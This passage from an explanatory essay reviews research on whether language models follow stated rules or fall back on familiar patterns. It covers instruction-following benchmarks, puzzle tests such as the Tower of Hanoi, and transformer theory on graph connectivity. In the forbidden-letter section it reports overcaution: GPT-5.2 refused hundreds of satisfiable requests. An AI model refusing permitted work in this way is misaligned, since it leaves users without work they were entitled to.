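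The effect is much larger when people write the instructions. In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) had models place and stack coloured parts on an 8 × 8 grid. Each arrangement had two sets of instructions, one generated from a fixed template and one written by a person. The template might read "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column", while the person wrote "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge." The table compares two older models with the one person who tried to rebuild the arrangements from the human-written instructions.

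| Solver | Simple boards, template | Simple boards, human-written | Boards with repeated objects, template | Boards with repeated objects, human-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87% | 43% | 86% | 25% |
| One person | Not tested | 98% | Not tested | 76% |

On the boards with repeated objects, the person also failed about a quarter of the time, so some of those instructions were probably unclear. GPT-4o's answers broke the required format in 28% of these cases, but never with the template. These format errors account for much of its fall from 100%. The simple boards are better evidence because the person followed nearly all the instructions and GPT-4o always used the correct format.

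Even there, the human wording requires more inference than the template. A horizontal bridge that starts in the first column covers the first two, so its right side is in column 2, and the cell below that is in row 2. The template states this position directly. A model could follow every rule of the grid and still make a mistake in this extra step. The experiment therefore shows that success with templates is a poor predictor of success with ordinary language, but it does not show that the models matched the template's pattern.

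Results from training on templates hint that models might depend on how instructions are worded. Seven models trained only on template instructions for boards with repeated objects solved between 59% and 64% of new boards described with templates. They solved between 10% and 23% of the same kind of board when people wrote the instructions.

### Stating more of the required behaviour

A clear instruction can still leave out details, as the brick prompt did with the length of a brick. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured what happens when people supply more of the missing details. They asked 72 people to write a short Python program with help from ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times, and the other was to decide whether limited resources could meet a set of requests.

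A third of the participants gave the model the task description without filling in a form. Another third first filled in a form covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer form that also covered what must always hold, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases, and how it should choose between equally good results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

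| Preparation | Average tests failed, of 33 | Tests of conditions that must always hold: failed | Tests for unsupported assumptions: failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Short form | 19.7 | 85% | 50% |
| Long form | 11.4 | 31% | 24% |

The short form made little difference, but the long form nearly halved the failures. The difference was far too large to be due to chance in a simple comparison of the three groups. A model that adjusted for the task gave a similar estimate, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

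Many of the failures in the first group involved rules that were never stated. The researchers based the hidden tests partly on what they considered plausible for each task, and the description of the meeting task mentions only "typical working hours". A program that assumed a day from 8 to 6 could fail a test that assumed 9 to 5. When a specification leaves out a detail, the model has to guess, and the most familiar guess is often the best. Pattern matching is then the right approach, and a low score indicates a problem with the specification.

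The experiment also can't separate the effect of the longer text from the effect of writing it. Someone who has just listed the unusual cases is more likely to notice when the code ignores them. The participants' predictions suggest this happened. Those with no form overestimated their programs' success on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, and those with the long form underestimated it by 22. The long-form group had some reason for caution, since only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

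## More rules and longer tasks

A more detailed specification leaves a model less to guess but gives it more rules to follow at once. Some testers deliberately increase this load by adding rules to a short task or by lengthening a task that has only a few. Scores can fall close to zero in both kinds of test. Much of this drop can be predicted from arithmetic alone, although several researchers have taken it as a sign that models don't really work from rules. A writer who keeps each rule 95% of the time, and whose failures are independent, will keep all of 20 rules only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

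### Writing rules that a program can check

Many of these tests are modeled on IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted a test that needed neither human markers nor another model as judge, so they collected 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times, and built about 500 prompts from them.

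IFEval prompts contain few rules. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 1.5 per prompt. Models have also overfitted to IFEval's 25 rule types, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which reports that a successor called IFBench showed their skill with those rules didn't fully carry over to new ones.

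### One to twelve rules

Vasileva's own test has 36 types of rule. Some concern letters or words, such as a ban on one letter. Others set a requirement for the whole text, such as an exact number of sentences, or for how its parts relate, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the one before. A program draws between one and twelve rules and throws out combinations it recognises as contradictory. Each prompt then asks for a short text that follows all of its rules. Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts, and programs checked the answers against every rule.

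With one rule, 71% of the answers were valid, compared with 5.7% with eight rules and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5, the best model by a wide margin, dropped below 50% at seven rules, and twelve of the fifteen models did so at three or fewer. Vasileva calls this drop a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing.

The average curve falls gradually, with no threshold at any particular number of rules. Vasileva's own formula for it is close to an exponential in which each added rule removes about 31% of the remaining successes, so the biggest drop in percentage points comes with the second rule.

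Vasileva attributes the collapse to the multiplication of success rates, but that explains the smaller part of GPT-5.5's collapse. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the model's published success rates on single rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Rate at which GPT-5.5 kept each rule | All rules kept, if failures are independent | All rules kept, if the rate had stayed at 98.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
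| 1 | 98.4% | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 67% | 94% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 17% | 88% |
| 12 | 53.0% | 0.05% | 82% |

If GPT-5.5's success rate on each rule had stayed the same as rules were added, it would still have followed all twelve about four times in five. Most of the decline happened because that rate fell.

GPT-5.5's failures weren't fully independent either. With six rules, it followed each rule 85.8% of the time. If failures were independent, 40% of its answers would have been valid, but at least 50% were, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular answers. One reason is that rules can depend on the same feature of the text. If a model writes six sentences instead of five, it breaks both the sentence-count rule and the rule that the sentences' first letters spell a five-letter word.

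Vasileva reports a similar surplus over what independence predicts for all the models together, falling from 26 points with one rule to 1 point with twelve. The 26-point surplus can't be a real effect, because a single rule has no other rules to interact with. The baseline seems to use each rule's success rate averaged across all rule counts, which is too low for prompts with few rules.

### Why each rule gets harder to keep

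Rules can make each other harder to follow without contradicting each other. A 50-word text is easy to write, but if it also can't repeat a word or use the letter *r*, each of the three rules becomes harder to follow. A careful person would also break each rule more often when the rules are combined, although the study has no human scores to show how much more often.

The models also had too few tokens to work with. Most were limited to 4,096 for their answer, including any reasoning they wrote out. When Claude 4.7 Opus got 16,384 tokens instead, it rose from tenth place to second. In a later experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below 50% at five rules instead of three, and the only change that mattered was a higher token limit.

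Some of the prompts may have been impossible to satisfy. One rule bans digits, and another requires the text to state its own length as a numeral ("42", not "forty-two"). The published list of rejected pairs doesn't include these two, but it uses labels from an earlier version of the test, so the actual program may have caught them. A random draw of eight rules includes both about 4% of the time, and a draw of twelve about 10%, so an oversight like this would lower scores most on the prompts with the most rules.

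The programs also made mistakes. Vasileva had a model re-examine samples of near misses and confirmed its findings by hand. In about 27% of the sampled near misses on one ordering puzzle, the tested model had the right order but wrote the list in a form the checker couldn't read. The final scores still include this error.

As rules were added, compliance with structural and ordering rules fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words or letters. The models always wrote the exact number of sentences when that was the only rule, but did so only 54% of the time across all numbers of rules. They included a few required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 80% of the time overall. Pattern matching would make constraints on the whole text fail first, but so would ordinary carelessness, because any sentence can throw off the sentence count, while a required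 word has to appear only once.

### A forbidden letter

The rule to avoid a given letter everywhere in the text is the most informative of the 36, because Vasileva sorted the failures on it into hand-built categories. The models failed this rule 5,267 times.

| What happened | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| The text itself used the letter | 4,022 |
| The model declined, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 |
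| The model restated the rule, naming the letter | 210 |
| The checker mishandled capital letters | 46 |

In the third kind of failure, a model might write an essay without *j* and then add a note that it avoided the letter *j*. The note breaks the rule as stated, but the model plainly understood the rule and applied it to the essay.

Models with similar failure totals can fail in very different ways. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times and Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times, but 443 of GPT-5.2's failures were refusals, while all of Llama's were real violations. Refusing a request that can be met is a fault, but a system that only produced the usual sort of text wouldn't refuse. GPT-5.5 had only eight real violations.

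In 71% of the real violations, the letter first appeared in the first fifth of the response. Vasileva concludes that models use the letter almost at once or not at all. If the texts averaged one stray letter, placed at random, the first would fall in the first fifth only about 29% of the time. Reaching 70% would take an average of about six, which is roughly how often the letter *c* appears in an ordinary 50-word passage. Many of these texts therefore look like normal prose in which the ban had little effect, rather than careful writing with an occasional slip.

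Missing tags explain some of these early violations. The models had to put their answers between tags, but over a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers lacked them. In those cases, the checker also read the model's reasoning, where a forbidden letter would appear almost immediately. DeepSeek's typical first violation came 1% of the way into the text. But the Llama models nearly always used the tags, and their typical first violation still came in the first seventh of the text.

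The number of rules doesn't seem to explain why the models broke the ban on a letter. They followed it 47% of the time when it was the only rule and 51% of the time overall. For the weaker models, then, failures on this rule are better evidence of habit overriding a rule than the collapse at twelve rules is.

### Letter rules without sentences

Models can follow a letter rule perfectly in a different setting. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The player makes words of at least four letters from seven given letters, one of which must appear in every word. With A, G, I, L, N, O and a required W, "wagon" counts but "along" doesn't.

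They tested seven models under 39 combinations of settings and, surprisingly, no final answer contained a word with a forbidden letter. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, found no valid words on half the puzzles when it answered without thinking, so it would be worth confirming that nothing filtered the lists before scoring. If the result holds, it probably differs from Vasileva's because a model writing a list never needs "the" or "for" to finish a sentence.

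The models' weakness was finding words. GPT-5-mini found 68% of the accepted words at its best setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 57%, and the best Qwen model found 23%. The models missed some very common words. "Data" was missing from 94% of their lists, though 91% of human players found it. "Loll" was missing from 98% of the lists, though 83% of players found it. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models pass over words with unusual letter patterns because they treat such patterns as improbable, which would be a form of pattern matching. Their experiment didn't test this.

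The evidence for it is weaker than those percentages suggest. Thirty of the 39 combinations used Qwen models, which missed most words of any kind, and the average four-letter word was missing from about 73% of the lists. The human players could also use hints. Tuck and Verma ran the Qwen models with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of any token already used. If a model writes "papa" as "pa" and "pa", the penalty makes the second "pa" less likely. "Papa", "nana" and "loll" are all on their list of puzzling omissions. Leaving out a word also doesn't break any of the rules about letters.

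### Two rules that compete

Purpura and colleagues used rules closer to those in office work, such as keeping paragraphs short or answering in a particular data format. Each of their 4,000 prompts asks for something like a marketing email and adds one to 20 rules from a set of 21. They report how often each of seven models followed each rule across all the prompts, so the rates don't show how well a model follows a rule given on its own.

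The most striking result is that the two Llama models almost always followed a rule to organise the body of the text into lists using only dashes, while DeepSeek-R1 8B almost never did. Purpura and colleagues treat this as a weakness of particular models, but the scores are worth comparing with those for a rule that requires the body to be organised into two or three paragraphs.

| Model | Used dash lists | Used two or three paragraphs |
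| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7% | 95% |

Apart from Mixtral, the models that did badly on one rule did well on the other. Since the test balances its rules across prompts of every length, about 63% of the prompts with the list rule should also have had the paragraph rule. A model that wrote paragraphs whenever both rules appeared, and lists otherwise, would score about 37% on lists. Gemini and Qwen scored close to that, so they may have been able to write dashes but resolved the conflict differently from Llama. DeepSeek's 7% is too low for this explanation, so DeepSeek must often have broken the list rule even when no other rule conflicted with it.

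Compliance dropped for nearly all the models once a prompt had more than 15 rules. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to follow the earlier rules, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral tended to follow the later ones. Vasileva, who tested at most twelve rules, found that order had almost no effect. Some of the highest scores in this study mean little, because GPT-4o-mini judged the rules that a program couldn't check. It scored every model at 99% or higher for avoiding contradictions.

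### Puzzles that grow

Lengthening a puzzle makes it more demanding without adding any rules. The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

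Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The fourth is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle described earlier. Each model tried every size of each puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

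Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

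Shojaee and colleagues also put the full solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. The model only had to carry it out, but its accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Critics replied that the procedure is famous and the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle and got the same result. This is good evidence that the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps rather than finding them.

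### How compounding makes a cliff

As in the earlier pair-counting example, a constant error rate can make a model fail a long task. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* moves correctly with probability *pᵗ*. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
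| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Almost 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, adding four discs lowers its score from 77% to 2%. This looks like a sudden drop on a graph of score against number of discs, even though the accuracy per move hasn't changed. Plotted against the number of moves, the same scores form a smooth curve.

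Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in a newer study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell rapidly past a size specific to each puzzle, often by more than 50%. They hypothesize that accuracy would decline gradually if models were genuinely reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But they also give the formula *pᵗ* for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it produces a sharp collapse. By their own arithmetic, an abrupt decline on that puzzle doesn't show which of the two a model is doing.

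### Objections to the puzzle tests

*The Illusion of Thinking* drew several replies within weeks, including one about the length of the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates ten tokens per move, though its first version stated five while using ten in its formulas. At ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve discs takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. If a model also had to repeat the whole list after every move, seven discs would exceed the limit. The prompt didn't ask for this repetition, though it did ask for a complete list of moves for each solution the model considered.

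Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than twelve discs. They answer that the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, well within the output limit, and that the first illegal move came long before the end. With eight discs, it typically came around move 40 of 255. Running out of space can cut an answer short, but it doesn't explain an illegal move that early.

Another objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a three-person boat, no more than five pairs can cross. Shojaee and colleagues had originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for failing them. This is a serious error in a test of rule following, because the right answer was to say the task was impossible. They now use only the solvable sizes. They note that the models mostly failed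 from three pairs onwards, where a solution takes 11 moves, so the main finding still holds.

Critics also blamed randomness in the choice of tokens. In response, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, and it failed at eight discs, where it had solved 18% with the usual randomness. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not other mistakes. If the model gives a wrong move the highest probability, it will choose that move every time at temperature 0.

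### Where the first mistake comes

The position of the first illegal move is the best evidence in the dispute, and it counts against a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, a first error typically around move 40 would mean the model gets about 2% of its moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time.

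This is even odder because the eight-disc solution is built from five-disc solutions. The first 31 moves solve the puzzle for five discs, apart from the peg where the stack ends up. Move 32 shifts the sixth disc, and the next 31 moves shift the five discs again. A model that fails around move 40 is therefore failing at something it can do when the puzzle is small. Claude even failed earlier with twelve discs, before move 50, than with ten, where it got past move 100.

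So the size of the puzzle changes how the model behaves from early on. Reliance on familiar sizes would explain this, and so would a tendency to take shortcuts when the answer will be long. The shorter chains of thought near the point of collapse fit the second explanation well.

Claude failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, usually by about the fourth move, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The number of moves can't explain this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger crossings are rarer on the web, so the model may be less familiar with them. But a crossing also requires the model to search for a plan, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a simple procedure, so familiarity isn't the only possible explanation.

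### Adding numbers for a long time

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure execution alone. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to many common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "table" is −30, receiving "apple" and then "table" takes the total from 0 to 12 to −18. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what the prompt supplies.

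They also turned *pᵗ* around to ask how long a task a model can finish. The number of steps it completes with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one.

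All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first addition, but without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The error rate evidently rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier total correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when they inserted errors into the record, and it fell more with more errors.

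This is a better test for pattern matching than the collapse. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the recorded total is 45 when the true total is 40, and the next number is 3, 48 is correct. Someone following the rule has no reason to add less accurately after a wrong total, but a system that continues a text in the same manner would tend to, because a record full of mistakes looks like one in which more will follow. Sinha and colleagues propose essentially this explanation. Without thinking, larger models were no less affected.

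The planted errors did not affect reasoning models, which could also do far more additions in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. If these figures use the paper's usual threshold of a 50% chance of success, and if a Tower of Hanoi move were as easy as an addition, Claude 4 Sonnet would solve the ten-disc puzzle about 19% of the time and GPT-5 about 71%.

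Sinha and colleagues argue that *The Illusion of Thinking* mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Their experiment shows that execution can fail on its own, and their argument also fits the finding that hints about procedure didn't help. But the experiment doesn't explain the early illegal moves, because a first mistake has no earlier mistake in the answer to build on, and the puzzle tests mostly used reasoning models, which planted errors didn't disturb.

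### Telling slips from habits

If a model's performance collapses when it is given more rules or a longer task, it is unreliable under those conditions. It may still have been following the rules when there were fewer of them or the task was shorter. The collapse gives little indication of why the model failed, so a tester has to examine the errors.

A slip should usually land near the right answer. One of Vasileva's prompts asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words, corrected itself and ended with 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Two of the three pairs are off by one. That is a slip by a model that was working from the rule. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences, then a fourth, then the first three again in reverse order. (The rule didn't forbid repetition.)

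A high partial score can be misleading when ordinary text would score nearly as well. The models averaged a partial score of 79% on the rule never to repeat a word, which Vasileva interprets as a sign that they understood it. But if the score measures the share of words that are different, a normal short paragraph written without knowing the rule might do about as well.

Slips should also change from one attempt to the next. Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer was valid. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 83% of cases, a gain of 53 points. If attempts were independent, the three models would have gained between 51 and 54 points, but they gained only 22 to 24. The five answers nearly always differed in wording but tended to fail on the same prompts. Much of the failure therefore depends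 on the prompt and not on luck. These results don't show whether the models fall back on a habit or the combination of rules is just hard.

An error that the tester can predict in advance, like the base-10 answer to a base-9 sum, would settle the matter. The Tower of Hanoi could provide one. The tester could use three discs and start the smallest on the middle peg, leaving the other two where they usually are. The solution still takes seven moves, and only the first one changes. A model prone to slips should do as well as on the ordinary puzzle, with its errors scattered over the seven moves. A model reciting the famous solution would first try to move the smallest disc from its usual starting peg, even though it isn't there.

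## What theory and small trained models say about connectivity and legality

A large model's errors are only weak evidence of their cause, because outsiders don't control its training and can inspect little of its computation. With a small network, researchers can choose every training example, examine the finished network, and sometimes prove what a network of a given size can compute. They have studied connectivity and legality (whether each move in a board game obeys the rules) this way.

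### Separate pairs and long chains

Checking whether any bricks overlap can be split into independent checks. With fifty bricks, 1,225 people could each check one pair at the same time, and they would then only need to ask whether anyone had found an overlap. Extra people help less with connectivity, because whether the first brick in a long chain is linked to the last depends on every joint between them, and someone has to combine the answers.

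Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a famous result about this difference in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. Each of its detectors covers a small patch of a picture, and the network adds up the detectors' weighted outputs and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. A perceptron can check non-overlap on a grid by deducting a point for every cell that holds two pieces and accepting only a total of zero. It can't check connectivity on a large grid, as these four drawings show:

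```
      A              B              C              D

  #########      #########      #########      #########
  #.......#      #........      ........#      .........
  #########      #########      #########      #########
  .........      ........#      #........      #.......#
  #########      #########      #########      #########
```

Each drawing has three long bars, with one linking square at the left end and one at the right. B and C are connected. In A the bottom bar is disconnected, and in D the top bar is. Moving the right-hand square down turns A into B and changes the total by *r*. Moving the left-hand square down turns A into C and changes the total by *l*. Making both moves turns A into D. If the bars are so long that no detector covers both ends, the two changes add, so the total changes by *r* + *l*.

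The totals for B and C must pass the threshold and the total for A must not, so *r* and *l* are both positive. But then D's total is higher than B's, so the perceptron wrongly accepts D. Minsky and Papert also proved that detectors covering scattered cells don't solve the problem unless the number of cells per detector grows with the size of the picture.

A transformer is much more powerful than a perceptron. In each of its layers, the computation for one token can use any other token it has access to, however far away. The 1969 proof therefore doesn't apply to transformers, and the question becomes how many layers a transformer needs to determine connectivity.

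### What a fixed number of layers can compute

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) finds that one layer is enough for graph tasks that need only a single look-up or sum. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. Checking for non-overlap is close to this kind of task, since the network can look up, for each brick, whether another one covers the same place. For connectivity, the paper proves that a one-layer transformer's width, the amount of information it carries for each token, must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The same is true for detecting loops, a task related to the Loopy puzzles on which models scored badly.

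No comparable proof covers transformers with several layers. The usual argument relies on the theorem that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can closely imitate any transformer of fixed depth. The gates in such a circuit count their inputs and compare the count with a threshold, and the problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. The argument also relies on the conjecture that no such circuit family can decide connectivity for graphs of every size.

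Connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. The conjecture therefore amounts to saying that L is not contained in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the conjecture as common, and theorists were still treating it as unproved that year. Summaries sometimes omit this condition. For example, *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) says unconditionally that these transformers can't solve connectivity. Bricks in a plane also form only certain graphs, so determining whether they are connected may be easier than the general problem.

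Even if the conjecture is true, it says nothing about graphs of a particular size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can decide connectivity by doubling. It first records which nodes are directly linked. If it has recorded a route from *i* to *k* and another from *k* to *j*, it then records one from *i* to *j*, so every round doubles the length of the routes it can detect. Their construction uses two layers per round and 18 others, so a transformer with *d* layers can handle *n* nodes if

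18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ ≤ *d*,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, which is typical of a smaller language model, there is room for seven rounds and therefore 128 nodes. With 80 layers there is room for 31 rounds and about 2.1 billion nodes.

Merrill and Sabharwal's description of the second limit as practically unbounded holds only for depth, because the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 nodes. The construction also receives a complete table of links, whereas a model judging bricks would have to work out the links from coordinates. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

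On a related task, training results did come close to the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the order of five items through a long series of rearrangements. According to their fitted line, a network with 6 layers can track about 23 rearrangements and one with 24 layers about 310. Widening the network was an extremely inefficient way to track more rearrangements.

A chain of thought can substitute for layers if it is long enough. If the conjecture holds, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve connectivity in general with a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, which for 128 bricks is on the order of seven tokens. A model can run the same procedure as a checker by writing down each brick it reaches, but this takes at least one entry per brick. *Let Me Think!* argues that a single long chain can match exponentially many short ones. If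 so, a vote over many brief answers would be a poor substitute for one long chain.

### A staircase of ten bricks

The number of nodes is a crude measure of difficulty. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, use the diameter instead, which is the number of links in the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes. A solid 5 × 5 block of grid squares has a diameter of 8, while a row of just twelve squares has a diameter of 11.

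Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide connectivity for every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. For example, in a staircase of 4-stud bricks at (0,0), (2,1), (4,2) and so on, each brick is two studs further along and one level higher than the last. Each brick joins only the ones immediately before and after it, so a staircase of ten bricks has a diameter of 9, which is the limit for two transformer layers.

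For each brick, the network keeps a record of other bricks linked to it. At the start, the record for brick 1 contains only brick 2. The records for bricks 1 and 3 both contain brick 2, so the first layer copies brick 3's record into brick 1's, which adds brick 4, three links away. In the second layer, the records for bricks 1 and 7 overlap at brick 4. Brick 7's record reaches as far as brick 10, so copying it into brick 1's links the bottom of the staircase to the top. A network that passed information only between neighbouring bricks would have needed nine layers instead of two.

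With twelve bricks, the diameter is 11 links. After two layers, the record for brick 1 reaches only brick 10, so the network misses three of the 66 pairs: 1 and 11, 1 and 12, and 2 and 12. If it had to classify the whole staircase, it would reject a valid construction. A third layer would extend the reach to 27 links.

Ye and colleagues also prove that, on large enough graphs, no network with L layers and no negative weights can correctly judge connectivity for pairs more than 3ᴸ links apart on every graph. For two layers, 23 nodes are enough for the proof to apply. Their trained networks had the same limit even though negative weights were allowed. On graphs with 24 nodes, a two-layer network was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine links apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers and 64 nodes, the limit was 27 links.

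### Counting neighbours instead

Having enough layers does not mean that a network learns the procedure. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of a more standard design on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible link was present with a probability of 8%. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. When the researchers tested them on two separate chains of ten nodes, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Each chain has a diameter of 9, so the task was within reach of two layers. (The scoring was strict, since one wrong pair out of 190 counted as a complete failure.)

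To explain this, Ye and colleagues separate the simplified network's weights into two parts. One part combines information only between linked nodes and carries out the procedure above. The other uses only the number of neighbours each node has, so it tends to classify two nodes as connected if both have many. This shortcut works fairly well on random graphs with about 1.5 neighbours per node on average, because the nodes with more neighbours usually belong to the same large component.

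The shortcut fails on the two separate towers described earlier, with bricks A and B in one and C and D in the other. Every brick has exactly one neighbour, so a network that uses only neighbour counts must score the pair A and B the same as the pair A and C. If it accepts A and B, which are joined, it also accepts A and C, which are in different towers, and so it treats the two towers as one construction. The LEGO test's loose definition of connectivity is itself a neighbour count.

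The training graphs determine whether the model relies on the procedure or the shortcut. When a graph contains connected nodes too far apart for the procedure, only the shortcut can reduce the error on those nodes, so training strengthens it. When all the graphs are within the procedure's limit, the shortcut mainly causes the model to call separate components connected, so training weakens it. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing every graph with a diameter above 9 from the training set. The standard two-layer transformer then succeeded on the two chains.

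Removing too many graphs from the training data also does harm. A one-layer network has a diameter limit of 3, but when trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2, it failed at 3. Including graphs of diameter 4 disrupted learning again, although a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

This account doesn't fit Ye and colleagues' report that adding layers didn't help on the original 20-node graphs. Three layers can handle a diameter of 27, and a 20-node graph can't have a diameter above 19, so the failures can't have been caused by training graphs beyond the limit, because there were none. The lack of training graphs near the deeper networks' limit may have contributed.

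### Grids and separate chains

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) study a different problem, in which the network must learn one fixed graph during training. Each training example is a pair of nodes, labeled by whether a route leads from the first to the second. The test uses pairs held out of training. The links have directions, so a route from *u* to *v* doesn't imply one from *v* to *u*.

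The networks learned two-dimensional grids almost perfectly, and larger networks did better. On a grid whose links run only right and up, a route leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, a route leads from (1,2) to (3,2) but not to (3,1). A network can therefore answer by assigning suitable coordinates to the nodes and comparing two positions, without following any links, and Roy and Saparov propose that the networks did this.

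Comparing positions fails for a graph made of separate chains, because nodes in different chains are not connected, whatever their positions. With ten chains, test accuracy rose from about 60% for 50 nodes in total to about 80% for 100 and nearly 100% for 200 or more. Making the network larger didn't help. With 100 nodes in total, the networks did well on one or five chains and worse on ten, fifteen or twenty.

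By the paper's description, at most a third of the test pairs are connected, so always answering "no" would score at least 67%. The published pseudocode implies that it would score 83%. The lower figures, such as 60% or 80%, are therefore no evidence that the network learned connectivity.

The networks may also do better on larger graphs because more examples of longer routes remain in the training data. Ten chains of five nodes contain only 60 connected pairs more than one step apart, and the test removes 40 of them from the training data. Ten chains of twenty nodes contain 1,710 such pairs, so the same test removes about 2%. The networks may need many examples of longer routes more than they need a particular graph shape.

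The success on grids shows that a model may answer a connectivity question correctly without tracing links. Removing a brick from the middle of the staircase leaves the other bricks' coordinates unchanged but disconnects the top from the bottom.

### Othello-GPT

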